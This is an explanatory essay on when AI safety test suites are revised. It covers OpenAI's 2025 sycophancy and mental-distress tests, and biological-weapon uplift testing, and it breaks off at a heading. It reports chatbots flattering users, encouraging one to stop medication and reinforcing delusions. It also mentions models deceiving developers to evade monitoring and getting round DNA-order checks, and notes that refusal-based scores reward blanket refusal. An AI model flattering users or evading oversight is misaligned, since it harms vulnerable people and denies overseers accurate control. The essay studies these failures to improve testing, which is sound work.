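# When to revise AI safety tests: after incidents or ahead of them

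## What it means to revise a safety test suite

An AI safety evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something dangerous, such as help a user break into a computer network, or tends to behave badly, for example by deceiving the people who rely on it. AI developers run these tests before they release a model, and government institutes and independent groups run their own. The results affect whether a company releases the model, to whom, and with what safeguards.

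Safety tests go out of date. Models improve until they pass every test, people start using them for purposes the testers never considered, and harms appear that no test covers. Someone then has to revise the tests, either after an incident, using it as a guide, or beforehand, working from a forecast or a scenario.

Few settled practices exist for revising AI safety tests. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Between Rigor and Reality*, interviewed five people who build safety benchmarks, which are published tests with a fixed set of prompts and a standard way of scoring the answers. One updated his benchmark regularly. The other four had not changed theirs since publication and had no plans to, mostly because updating takes time and money and brings little reward. One did not know whether anyone was using his. The sample was small and recruited through the researchers' own contacts and social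 media, but the paper's survey of earlier work also found no established norms for when to revise or retire a benchmark. Companies seem to revise their internal tests more often. The interviewees from industry described private tests that change constantly as staff read user logs and attack their own models. Companies rarely let outsiders see those tests.

### What a suite contains

An evaluation suite is the set of tests, scoring rules and pass marks that a developer or institute applies to a model. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines a task as a single test with defined inputs and success criteria, and a trial as one attempt at a task. A grader scores the attempt, and can be a piece of code, a second AI model working from written criteria, or a person. Graders can go wrong in simple ways. For example, an AI agent (a model that uses software tools over many steps)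 may end a booking task by writing that it has booked the flight. A grader that checks only this message will pass the attempt even if the database holds no reservation.

Setting a pass mark is complicated because a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next. If a model succeeds at a task in 75% of trials, then over three trials it has about a 42% chance of succeeding every time (0.75³) and about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.25³). When the task is dangerous, the relevant figure is 98%, since a malicious user can keep trying until something works. When the task is to refuse a dangerous request, the relevant figure is 42%, because the tester wants the model to refuse every time.

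A revision can also change the conditions under which the tests are run. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network of government bodies that test AI, calls these the "evaluation protocol", which covers which items to include, how to format the prompts, how to query the model, and how to score its responses. A prompt that suits the model poorly reveals little about what the model could do with a better one, so a tester who wants an upper limit on a dangerous ability has to work at drawing out the model's best performance.

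A suite also needs a rule for what happens after a bad score. Failing a release-blocking test stops the model's release. With a tracked test, the developer records the result and may release the model anyway. OpenAI had both kinds in the spring of 2025. According to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), its "blocking evaluations" dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users, while its tests for hallucination (confident false statements) and deception were used more to track overall progress.

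Almost no safety tests measure harm itself. Testers instead measure a proxy, something easy to measure that stands in for the harm, such as the share of harmful requests a model refuses. In *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) describe a "proxy-of-a-proxy", in which a set of prompts stands in for the harm and a number stands in for the model's answers to those prompts. They point out that halving a model's toxicity score may not halve the harm to its users, because nobody has checked how the score relates to real-world harm.

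Tests also become less useful once they are saturated, meaning that the best models nearly all pass and their scores no longer distinguish them. Saturation creates a further problem for tests of dangerous abilities. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, an article from early 2025, describes how companies had been relying on their models' incompetence: a model that fails a biology quiz is unlikely to help anyone build a biological weapon. A perfect score, unlike a low one, doesn't set even a rough upper limit on what the model can do, since the model may be only just good enough for the test or far beyond it. Tests can saturate quickly; models reached human level on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions designed to be hard to look up, within a year of its release in 2023.

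### Three kinds of revision

The most obvious way to revise a suite is to add a test for a harm it did not cover. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) describes a benchmark that does this more or less automatically. Software monitors government regulation, compares each new policy with an existing list of risk categories, and proposes a new category when none fits. A second program then generates test prompts for that category.

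The same benchmark also replaces old prompts that no longer separate safer models from less safe ones. This is another kind of revision, which makes an existing test harder or more realistic. Qodo, a company that makes code-review software, revised its capability tests in a similar way. Its coding tests gave a model one attempt at each problem, and Anthropic's model Opus 4.5 looked unimpressive on them. The model had improved at longer, more complex work, so Qodo built new tests in which the model acts as an agent. These showed the improvement much more clearly, according to Anthropic.

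A tester can also keep the tasks and change how they are run or graded. This can move a score further than a new generation of models does. Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on the CORE-Bench benchmark. An Anthropic researcher then found that the grader was rejecting "96.12" where the answer key had "96.124991…", that some tasks were ambiguous, and that others involved chance, so nobody could reproduce them exactly. With the faults fixed and less restrictive software around the model, Opus 4.5 scored 95%. If the benchmark had tested a dangerous ability, the first score would have badly understated it. Keeping the questions secret is another change of this kind. The US standards agency NIST launched a programme in July 2026 that, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, prevents models from seeing the test data in advance.

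Adding a test to a safety suite doesn't affect existing scores. But if testers change the tasks or conditions of an existing test, they can't compare new results with those of earlier models unless they rerun those models on the revised test.

### What sets a revision off

An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or acted outside its permitted bounds. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) shows that official definitions vary widely. The OECD and EU AI Act definitions cover actual harm, while the AI Incident Database, a public archive, also includes near harms. California's SB 53 includes one type of event that need not have hurt anyone: a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially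 increases catastrophic risk. A company's promise to revise its tests after every "incident" therefore means different things under different definitions.

An incident-driven revision is a change that testers make to a suite because of an incident they have observed. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) is a very clear example. It recreates publicly reported incidents involving AI agents as controlled experiments, with matched comparison runs to check whether the suspected cause contributed to the harm. An anticipatory revision is a change that testers make before the kind of incident it addresses has occurred, based on a forecast, a scenario or a risk model. Some revisions fit neither description well. *AIR-BENCH Live*, for example, responds to new regulation, which may itself stem from an accident or from concern about one.

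A revision can also follow an incident but address a risk that was identified before it. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy before an April 2025 update made GPT-4o flatter its users, but the company began adding a sycophancy test to its release process only after withdrawing the update.

### Revision lag

Revision lag is the time from the day someone first describes a risk, or the day it first does harm, to the day a test for it can stop a release. Five dates go into it:

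1. Someone describes the risk, in a paper, a forecast or an internal discussion.
2. The harm begins.
3. Someone in a position to act notices the harm.
4. Someone builds a test for it.
5. The developer makes the test release-blocking.

In a purely incident-driven revision, the dates fall in this order, though the first may be missing if nobody foresaw the risk. In an anticipatory revision, the fourth date, and ideally the fifth, comes before the second, and with luck the harm never begins.

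Write t₁ to t₅ for the dates. When harm comes first and the test afterwards, the lag counted from the harm is t₅ − t₂, and it splits into three waits:

t₅ − t₂ = (t₃ − t₂) + (t₄ − t₃) + (t₅ − t₄)

Distinguishing the waits is useful because they have different remedies. Better monitoring shortens the time until someone notices. Building the test takes expertise and data, which can be hard to get. The last wait, from a working test to a blocking one, is mostly a management decision and could in principle take an afternoon. A long lag from the first description, t₅ − t₁, is not by itself evidence of neglect, because people describe many risks that never do any harm.

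### Four selection effects

A selection effect is a distortion that arises because the cases tested were not a fair sample of the cases that matter. Four of them come up again and again in safety testing:

- Tests built from past failures cover the ways in which earlier systems went wrong and leave out the ways in which nobody has yet seen one go wrong.
- Harms that go unreported never reach the people who write the tests.
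- Harms that are hard to measure lose their place to harms that a machine can score.
- Failures found only because someone looked reflect where people chose to look, so a clean record elsewhere means little.

Evidence on the size of these effects is patchy. Sidhu and colleagues find no widely adopted system for collecting near misses with AI, although mature high-risk fields routinely collect theirs. They also cite an analysis of incidents in generative-AI cloud services in which people, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of the cases. That figure covers only incidents that came to light, so it gives no estimate of what went unseen, but it does suggest how much a company would miss if it relied on its monitors alone. User complaints fill some of the gap, but Anthropic's guide describes them as sparse, self-selected and skewed towards severe problems. Harms that build up slowly,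 or that users enjoy at the time, will produce few complaints.

NAAIMES warns that automating grading pushes tests towards whatever a machine can easily score, and so towards proxies. Refusals are easy to count, but it is harder to work out whether a month of conversations left someone worse off.

In a January 2026 review, Yu and colleagues hand-coded 210 safety benchmarks from preprints and the main machine-learning, language-processing and AI-ethics conferences. They sorted the benchmarks by how aware the field was of each risk and how well it understood that risk. They found that 170 (81%) tested only for predefined, known risks, such as toxic language or a fixed list of prompts that trick a model into misbehaving. Yu and colleagues conclude that these benchmarks leave unforeseen failures unexamined. Another 33 covered risks that researchers expect but do not fully understand, for instance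 by searching automatically for new tricks. Five tested for problems that other research had documented but safety testing had overlooked. Two looked for behaviour that nobody had foreseen, such as herding among several interacting models.

The 81% figure is arguably generous to the field, because a program that searches for new tricks will find new examples of a familiar kind of failure, not a new kind. If benchmarks must be able to find new kinds of failure, only two of the 210 qualify. However, the review presents its counts as indications of a trend. Coding stopped once further benchmarks showed no new patterns, a method better suited to finding every type of flaw than to estimating how common each one is. The review also covers published benchmarks, which the private suites of large developers may or may not resemble.

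### The case for waiting and the case for acting early

The argument for basing tests on past incidents has three premises. First, if a deployed system did something, systems of that sort can do it. Second, incidents show which harms matter. Third, forecasts are sometimes wrong, so testers who rely on them will prepare for harms that never come and miss some that do. If these premises hold, people with limited time should take their tests from what has already gone wrong.

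Anthropic advises teams to begin with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures. *Child Safety in Generative AI* (Kong, 2026) reports a concern among researchers that lists of risks derived from regulation or theory may not capture how deployed systems fail, and bases its child safety evaluation on incidents and expert guidance instead. Incidents also differ in severity, but most tests don't distinguish between levels of harm. Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks in the January review did so, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for the levels they used.

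The premise that incidents show which harms matter is the weakest one, because incidents show only the harms that somebody noticed and reported. The selection effects above make these differ from the harms that matter. There are also other ways to learn what matters in practice. Yu and colleagues used usage data, without waiting for an accident, to weight benchmark failure rates by how common each type of request is. They found that systems with similar scores could differ tenfold in the risk implied for deployment.

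Those who want to revise tests before incidents occur argue that some harms cannot be allowed to happen even once. This is hard to dispute for an engineered pandemic, the usual example, but it applies to only a few harms and is no reason to think testers should have foreseen flattery. Advocates of early revision also argue that incidents reveal the faults of older models. By the time a test exists, developers may have fixed the fault that inspired it, while newer models can have new faults because they have new capabilities. This is true, but some faults persist or come back, which is why developers keep old failures in their suites as regression tests.

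The argument also assumes, though its supporters do not always say so, that people can describe a harm well enough before it happens to write a test that would catch it. This is its weakest premise. Yu and colleagues hold that nobody can fully specify safety requirements in advance. Without an incident there is also nothing to check the test against, so when a model passes, it may be safe or the test may be the wrong one. Anthropic recommends writing tests for abilities that its agents do not yet have, but a company knows what product it is planning, and nobody knows as much about a future accident. Risk models are meant to strengthen the premise by breaking the path from a model's abilities to a harm into steps and putting a probability or quantity on each. They make the guesswork explicit and let others correct it one step at a time, though somebody still has to think of the path first.

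## ChatGPT in 2025: tests for flattery and mental distress added after harm

In 2025 OpenAI twice added tests to its safety suite after ChatGPT had behaved harmfully. In the spring it added a test for sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter people and agree with them. In the autumn it added tests of how the model treats people who are in mental distress or emotionally dependent on it. The company published dates and some scores for both, which makes it possible to estimate the revision lag and examine how much the new tests helped.

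### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and finished the next day. The new version flattered people and encouraged their anger, doubts and rash plans. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), a summary by four former US government technologists, lists replies that users reported. In one, ChatGPT praised an absurd business idea. In another, it told a user that it was proud of them after they said they had stopped taking their medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls.

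By Sunday OpenAI's staff could see from early use that the model was not behaving as they wanted. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday 28 April they began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day. OpenAI published its longer analysis on 2 May.

OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning, in which reward signals rate the model's answers and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. In OpenAI's early assessment, this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked like an improvement when the company tried it separately, so only a test of the combined model could have revealed the problem.

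### Why the tests looked good

OpenAI tested the combined model with offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of questions on subjects such as mathematics, coding and chat. The results were generally good, but none of the evaluations specifically measured sycophancy.

It also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of people using the old one. The measures included thumbs-up ratings, choices between two answers side by side, and how much people used the product. The new version did well on these too, but they had much the same weakness as the new reward signal. If people tend to press thumbs-up when a model flatters them, training on their ratings will produce flattery, and a test that counts those ratings will record the flattery as progress, however many users it includes.

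Researchers already had evidence that training AI on people's approval can reward wrong answers. Georgetown Law cites a 2023 Anthropic study of preference models, which are trained to predict which of two answers a person will like better. These models often scored a convincingly written answer that confirmed a user's misconception above a correct one that contradicted it. A longer test might have helped more than a larger one. In its first, shorter explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the problem on paying too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

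The only warning came from experienced staff, who talk to each new OpenAI model before release in what the company calls a "vibe check". Some of them reported that this model felt slightly off. Nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI released the model despite these concerns because its metrics were good, and later called this the wrong decision.

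That is easier to see now than it was in April. Testers may well feel that a model is slightly off before many releases that turn out fine, and it is hard to say how much weight their feeling deserved without knowing how often that happens. Still, spending a day or two trying to find out what bothered them would have done little harm.

Georgetown Law also cites a *Financial Times* report from 10 April, before the update, that OpenAI had substantially reduced the time and resources it gave to safety testing. It adds that five days later OpenAI dropped "mass manipulation" from the risks it checks before release. This evidence is circumstantial. More time might have produced a sycophancy test, but the testers had already noticed that something seemed wrong, and the company overruled them.

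### How long the lag was

Researchers described sycophancy in 2022, more than two years before the April rollout, and published further work on it in 2023. OpenAI also knew of the problem. Its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, included an instruction not to be sycophantic, and staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o "for a while". Two public test sets for sycophancy were available, one of them from Anthropic.

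The lag looks much shorter when counted from the harm. OpenAI noticed the problem within three days of starting the rollout and said on the eighth day that it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process. By August it had released GPT-5 and reported that the new model was less sycophantic. It is less clear when the test became able to block a release. OpenAI promised in May to treat faults of behaviour and personality as grounds for holding back a release, but it did not disclose which benchmarks it uses to decide, as Georgetown Law complained in July. Without a published pass mark, outsiders can't tell whether a particular sycophancy score would stop a release.

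The three-day figure also makes OpenAI's response look quick because it counts only from the update. AI models were sycophantic before April 2025, probably including GPT-4o. The update made the behaviour so blatant that people shared examples of it. If it had worsened slightly with each release, OpenAI might have taken far longer to notice.

The public test sets might not have prevented the episode, even if OpenAI had used them. Much of the research concerned factual questions, where a tester can check whether the model abandons a correct answer to please the user. The 2023 study, for example, used 266 common misconceptions, such as the belief that only volcanic activity forms mountains. Other studies looked at whether models echo a user's political or philosophical opinions. A user who says they have stopped taking their medication is not asking a factual question, and a model could do well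 on the misconceptions and still congratulate them. Using a flattery test would at least have given someone at OpenAI the job of looking for the problem.

According to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, OpenAI says that GPT-5 reduced sycophancy by more than two-thirds from its predecessor's level. OpenAI measured this itself. It had also changed its training as well as its tests, so it's unclear from the figure how much the test contributed. The test did at least give OpenAI a way to track sycophancy, which it had lacked in April.

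### Testing only for named faults

Critics objected at the time that OpenAI tested for faults somebody had already named, not for worrying behaviour in general, so the next unlisted fault would get through as sycophancy had. They wanted the company to work out what else might soon go wrong, write a test for every rule in the Model Spec, and let its expert testers delay a release until somebody had explained the testers' unease.

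OpenAI said it cannot predict every problem. It tests extensively for the severe risks it knows about, but it relies on real use to reveal subtler problems, such as a change in tone. "Sometimes our evals will lag behind what we learn in practice," it wrote.

That defence is fair when nobody could have foreseen the fault, but OpenAI had discussed sycophancy internally and forbidden it in writing. If OpenAI had tested every rule in the Model Spec, it would have tested for sycophancy, though somebody would still have had to choose the right examples. The critics' demand for a test of worrying behaviour in general is harder to meet, because a test requires a question and a way to score the answer. The nearest thing to it is probably having expert testers talk freely to the model, which was the part of the process that worked in April. OpenAI promised to give these testers more weight, and said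 it would block releases based on their impressions even when the A/B results looked good.

OpenAI still bases its tests largely on known failures. *How we measure alignment*, which describes tests used on the company's later GPT-6.2 models, says that staff often write a test after identifying a failure. They also monitor how models behave in training and in use, and have AI agents try to provoke misbehaviour.

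### Mental distress

OpenAI had already identified the next problem, emotional reliance, in its analysis of 2 May. It said that its researchers were studying the problem but that this work was not yet part of the release process. Nearly six months later, the company said that it had added this work to the process.

Meanwhile, reports of harm accumulated. A *New York Times* investigation, summarised by Georgetown Law in July, described people whose delusions ChatGPT had encouraged. According to the investigation, the chatbot convinced one man that he was living in a false reality and advised him to stop taking his anti-anxiety medication. Another man, diagnosed with bipolar disorder and schizophrenia, became romantically attached to the chatbot, grew increasingly erratic, and died after charging at police officers with a knife. In August, the parents of Adam Raine, who died by suicide in April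 at age 16, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to his death. By October 2026, people had filed at least 13 lawsuits over alleged harm from GPT-4o, according to Digital Trends, which cautions that such reports do not establish that the chatbot caused the harm.

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and noted in its system card (the safety report that accompanies a model) that it was working on better benchmarks for mental and emotional distress. On 26 August it published *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), which referred to "recent heartbreaking cases" and listed ways the company's safeguards had failed. For instance, the software that decides when to block a reply had sometimes underestimated how serious a conversation was. On 3 October the company updated the default model. On 27 October it described two new test sets in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025)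 and gave the models' scores on them.

The emotional-reliance set checks whether the model's replies break OpenAI's rules on unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT. The mental-health set checks whether replies break its rules for conversations in which a user shows signs of delusions, psychosis or mania. A second AI model grades the replies, and the score is the share that break no rule. OpenAI also ran the sets on the August version of its default model, which it had released before the sets existed. On emotional reliance, the August model scored 0.507 and the October model 0.976. On mental health, the scores were 0.273 and 0.926.

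OpenAI also said it would include both subjects in its standard safety testing of future models. That announcement came 178 days after the May analysis. A test ready by early August could have informed the release of GPT-5, and judging by these figures, the model would have done badly on it.

### What the October scores can show

OpenAI built the sets around cases that its existing models handled badly, and it warned that the error rates do not represent ordinary use. A score of 0.273 therefore does not mean that ChatGPT mishandled 73% of its conversations with people in distress. A test built this way takes longer to saturate, but choosing past failures also makes improvement easy to overstate.

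Suppose a model has a 10% chance of replying badly to each of 1,000 prompts. A tester runs each prompt once, gets about 100 bad replies, and keeps those 100 prompts as a new, difficult test set. The model's initial score on this set is 0 because the tester kept only failures. If the tester runs the set again without changing the model, each prompt still has only a 10% chance of a bad reply. The model therefore passes about 90 of the 100 prompts, and its score rises from 0 to about 0.90.

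This is an extreme case, since luck alone decided which prompts went into the set. If the model always failed the same 100 prompts and never failed the other 900, it would pass none of the 100 on a second run. Most real sets will fall between these two cases. If 50 of the prompts always fail and the other 950 each fail 5% of the time, the first run produces about 98 failures, and the unchanged model passes about 46% of them on a second run.

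A tester can remove this distortion by discarding the replies used to choose the prompts and scoring the old model on new replies to the same prompts. OpenAI may have done so. The August model scored 0.273 and 0.507, and it would have scored close to zero if OpenAI had chosen the prompts purely from that model's failures and reused the same replies. But the scores could also be higher because some of the prompts came from other models' failures. OpenAI wrote only that it built the sets around cases that its "existing models" handled badly.

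Even with new replies, a test made up of prompts that the older model failed can favor the newer one. Suppose two models each always fail 100 of 1,000 prompts, and their failures are unrelated. The newer model will fail only about 10 of the 100 prompts that the older one fails, so it will score 0.90 on them while the older model scores zero, even though the two would tie on the full thousand. This effect is probably smaller for OpenAI's two models, because the October version was an update of the August one and presumably kept many of its weaknesses.

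It is unknown how much of OpenAI's gain comes from selecting prompts that the older models failed. The addendum also gives scores on eleven older test sets, covering subjects such as hate, extremism and sexual content. Scores rose on ten and fell slightly on one, with an average gain of about 5 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 47 and 65 points on the new sets. Gains would be larger on the new sets if OpenAI's work on mental distress succeeded, but also if the selection of prompts exaggerated them. Testing the models on prompts chosen without looking at how any model answered them would help separate the two explanations.

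### The estimate of a 65 to 80% fall

OpenAI also estimated the October update's effect on real conversations, without relying on the difficult sets. According to *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the update reduced poor replies by 65% for mental health and for self-harm and suicide, and by about 80% for emotional reliance. A reply counts as poor if it does not fully comply with the company's "taxonomies", its detailed guides to how the model should and should not respond.

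Psychiatrists and psychologists also rated more than 1,800 replies to difficult conversations, comparing the new model with GPT-4o. The table compares the three kinds of evidence. The falls on the automated tests are calculated from OpenAI's scores.

| Subject | Automated tests: acceptable replies, August to October | Fall in poor replies on those tests | Estimated fall in real use | Fall compared with GPT-4o, rated by clinicians |
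|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and delusions | 27% to 92% | 89% | 65% | 39% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 77% to 91% | 61% | 65% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% to 97% | 94% | about 80% | 42% |

All the figures show improvement, so selection is unlikely to explain the whole gain. But the clinicians found much less improvement than the software did, when they should have found more because they were comparing the new model with the older GPT-4o. In August OpenAI had said that GPT-5 gave over 25% fewer poor replies than GPT-4o in mental health emergencies. If the October update removed 65% of the remainder, the total fall since GPT-4o would be about 74% (1 − 0.75 × 0.35), compared with the 39% that the clinicians found.

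Part of the difference may arise because the clinicians saw only difficult conversations. They also agreed with one another only 71 to 77% of the time, and inconsistent ratings tend to shrink any measured difference between two models. Another possible reason is that OpenAI used its taxonomies both to train the model and to grade it, and a model can learn to satisfy a written guide more thoroughly than it satisfies a psychiatrist. The clinicians' figures are arguably the safest to rely on, though OpenAI had recruited the clinicians, and members of the same group had written ideal answers for it.

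The estimate for real use is difficult because the conversations are rare. OpenAI put possible signs of psychosis or mania at 0.01% of messages, or 100 in every million. Software that caught 99 of those 100 but wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would produce about 10,000 false alarms. These matter a great deal for estimates of how many people are in trouble, but less for the percentage fall, as long as they dilute the figures before and after the update equally.

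OpenAI estimated that only 0.07% of its weekly users showed such signs, but that is 350,000 people based on the 500 million weekly users it had counted that spring.

### Long conversations

In its August 2025 post, OpenAI said that its safeguards worked better in short exchanges than in long ones because parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions wanting to die, but many messages later give an answer that it should have withheld. A test that grades only the reply to a single prompt would miss the later failure.

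In October OpenAI added a set of long test conversations about self-harm and suicide, based on real situations and chosen because they were the most likely to go wrong. It estimated that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable. Digital Trends reports that a year later the company said its newer models followed its safety policies in roughly 99% of replies in long simulated conversations about self-harm, compared with 86% for an earlier model.

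A model that follows the rules in 99% of its replies can still break them in more than 1% of conversations. If every reply has an independent 1% chance of breaking the rules, a conversation with 20 replies has an 18% chance of containing at least one that does. At 14% per reply, the earlier model's rate, the chance is 95%. The true shares are probably lower, because bad replies tend to cluster once a conversation has gone wrong, but per-reply scores will still make a model look safer than a count of the conversations that went wrong would.

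In *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), published on 13 November 2026, Anthropic draws on its own experience to recommend scoring the whole conversation. Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, quotes the company's argument against single-prompt tests, which is that people get harmful information out of a model by escalating gradually, so a model that handles the first message well may go wrong by the fifth. Business Standard describes an example in which a user asks for help finding a financially secure partner for a recently widowed relative. Each question seems harmless, but together they amount to planning a romance scam. Anthropic fails a model if it gives an inappropriate reply at any point in the conversation.

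Long conversations are harder to test than single prompts. If the tester writes the user's messages in advance, the later ones will respond to things the model never wrote. Anthropic has a second AI model play the user, so that each message responds to the last reply. The conversation then goes differently each time, so the tester has to run it repeatedly. The simulated user may also behave unlike a real person, especially one in a crisis. OpenAI has since tried replaying recent real conversations with a new model, so the user's messages are real up to the point where the new model takes over.

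Anthropic also warns against scoring models by how often they refuse. A model that refuses every question about suicide would score well but fail to direct people to help they need. OpenAI's October sets may share some of this weakness, because they check that a reply contains nothing forbidden, and a flat refusal would presumably pass.

When OpenAI described its tests for GPT-6.2, it was still expanding its testing of longer interactions, among other areas. It had identified the problem more than a year earlier.

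### Ordinary conversations and outside tests

The 2025 tests were about crises. In September 2026 OpenAI released a broader benchmark, explaining in *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) that most earlier evaluations had focused on emergencies and left a gap in what was known about everyday conversations. Incident-driven revision tends to leave this sort of gap, because mediocre advice about a difficult marriage doesn't lead to lawsuits. The benchmark has 1,215 synthetic conversations, 53.5% of them non-acute, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI pone a prueba las respuestas de la IA sobre salud mental*. For each conversation, two clinicians independently wrote criteria for a good reply and a third reviewed them. OpenAI found that models still have trouble asking for the right background and judging how urgent a situation is. It designed the benchmark, graded the replies with its own model,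 GPT-5.6 Sol, and published the results, so the scores are not independent evidence.

Better evidence comes from Transluce, a non-profit AI research lab, which published a large outside test in August 2026. It simulated more than 50,000 conversations, averaging about 20 messages each, between 77 versions of AI models and 157 invented users in a mental health crisis. More than 30 clinical experts helped define the behaviours that graders looked for. OpenAI and Anthropic supplied anonymised data on how people talk to their chatbots, which made the simulated users more realistic.

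GPT-4o, Anthropic's Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 reinforced delusions or mania in 69 to 82% of these conversations. The newest models did so in 2 to 36%, and recent models almost never endorsed or assisted suicide. Transluce could test the older models only through the developer interface, because the companies had removed them from their consumer apps, where they may have behaved differently. The gap is still large, and the kind of selection that may have inflated OpenAI's scores is less of a worry here because every model faced the same simulated users.

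Other companies' models improved along with OpenAI's, which makes it harder to credit OpenAI's tests for the improvement. Lawsuits, press coverage and general progress in training could all have contributed. Transluce also found that recent models were still willing to help with creative writing when the details suggested that the user was writing about their own suicide. The models seemed to treat the request as a practical task, a problem that a test of crisis replies could easily miss.

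Some failures occur outside the model. In August 2026 OpenAI announced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. Testers at a US child-safety group tried more than 4,000 prompts on ChatGPT, some before the teen version launched and some after. Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* rated the product an "unacceptable risk". The testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm and disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, but the parents' accounts received no alerts. Business Today's *ChatGPT for teens may not be as safe as parents think* adds that some of these conversations lasted up to an hour, and that alerts arrived only for much older accounts that already had weeks of sensitive conversations. ChatGPT also reportedly failed to refer the user to professional help or a hotline in more than a quarter of the cases where the testers thought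 it should. The institute receives some of its funding from the OpenAI Foundation and from companies whose products it assesses.

Grading the model's replies could have revealed the missed referrals but not the missing alerts, because a separate part of the product sends those. To find the alert fault, someone had to set up a new family account, hold the conversation and check whether the parent was notified.

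## Biological weapons tests: built before any incident

OpenAI wrote its tests for flattery and mental distress after ChatGPT had gone wrong with real users. Developers who test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon have no such cases to learn from, since nobody is known to have carried out an AI-assisted biological attack. They are also unwilling to wait for one, because a single epidemic could kill a very large number of people. OpenAI could withdraw the flattering version of GPT-4o within days, but withdrawing a model would not stop an epidemic started with its help.

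Developers therefore test in advance for "uplift", which is how much more people can do with a model than without it. Anthropic focuses on the risks with the largest consequences, and on whether a model can help someone through an entire long process that often fails, which takes much more than one alarming answer.

### From a threat scenario to a threshold

A test of this kind starts from a scenario that specifies the attacker, their goal and their resources. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes how the company chose scenarios for a model that browses the web and uses software tools. Staff and outside biosecurity experts looked for ones that were plausible given current science, gave AI a central role and led to severe harm. They settled on two main scenarios, in which either a novice or an expert uses the model to obtain or make a known biological threat and release it.

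They then divided each path into steps and picked out the "critical" ones. A step is critical if attackers who fail at it will give up or lose a lot of time, if many kinds of attacker face it, and if AI could help them greatly with it. This rules out hard steps that a model can't help with, as well as any step an attacker could skip, even if a model would make it easier.

Testers next work out what a novice would lack at a critical step. Often it is tacit knowledge, which laboratory workers pick up by practice and seldom write down, such as how to work out why an experiment has failed. Having a model guide someone through making a weapon would be unethical, so testers use a harmless task that seems to need the same ability. In one test, OpenAI gives the model a common published laboratory procedure containing a serious mistake, describes what happened when somebody followed it, and asks how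 to fix the procedure.

To set a baseline for model scores, OpenAI gave its 108 questions to 19 scientists with PhDs and at least a year of laboratory experience. Their median score was 42%. A model that reaches this level can arguably do some of the troubleshooting that a novice would otherwise need a trained scientist for.

OpenAI defines its "High" threshold in words, as the point where a model could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. Staff judge from all the results together whether a model has reached it. The company can release a model rated High only after putting strong enough safeguards in place, including screening every conversation with software and banning users who seek dangerous help. OpenAI understandably keeps the most detailed parts of its analysis private, so outsiders can't check whether each critical step has a test.

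### From multiple choice to trials with people

Many of the earlier tests were multiple-choice. Epoch AI, a research group, describes two: the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, which covers hazardous knowledge in biology and chemistry, and LAB-Bench, which covers a research assistant's tasks, such as designing procedures and reading figures. Tests like these are cheap and quick to grade, but models began to score near the maximum on some of them. Transformer pointed out that developers then needed another way to show that a model wasn't dangerous.

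One response was to write harder questions. Epoch AI considers the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about laboratory problems, substantially more informative. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. But models soon passed the experts on this test too, and in June 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos 5 model scored 56%. On a similar set of virology questions that OpenAI used in 2025, even the older GPT-4o beat the average human score.

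OpenAI also converted the 108 questions about faulty procedures from multiple-choice to short-answer to make them harder and more realistic. Web browsing then created a new problem, because a model might find an answer online without being able to work it out. OpenAI treats this as contamination, and after removing more of it, reported a lower score for its o3 model than the 43% it had published earlier. Removing it makes sense if the aim is to measure reasoning, but an attacker would not care whether the model worked out the answer or looked it up.

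As models learned to use tools, testers began to give them longer tasks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes tests of whether a model knows how to carry out a step from tests of whether it can carry out the step itself. Anthropic used both LAB-Bench and a set of knowledge questions for Claude Opus 4, according to a summary of the model's 2025 *System card*, but neither is on the company's June 2026 list. The automated tests it kept for known weapons are long planning tasks, the virology test, and a test of whether a model can get round the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders.

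None of these tests shows whether a person could make use of the model's help. To find out, testers give one group the model and another only the internet, then compare the results. In 2025 Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), which compared seven developers that July, found no such trial at the other six. The time required may be part of the reason, since a trial needs dozens of hours from each participant, while a question set can run overnight.

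### Safeguards without proof

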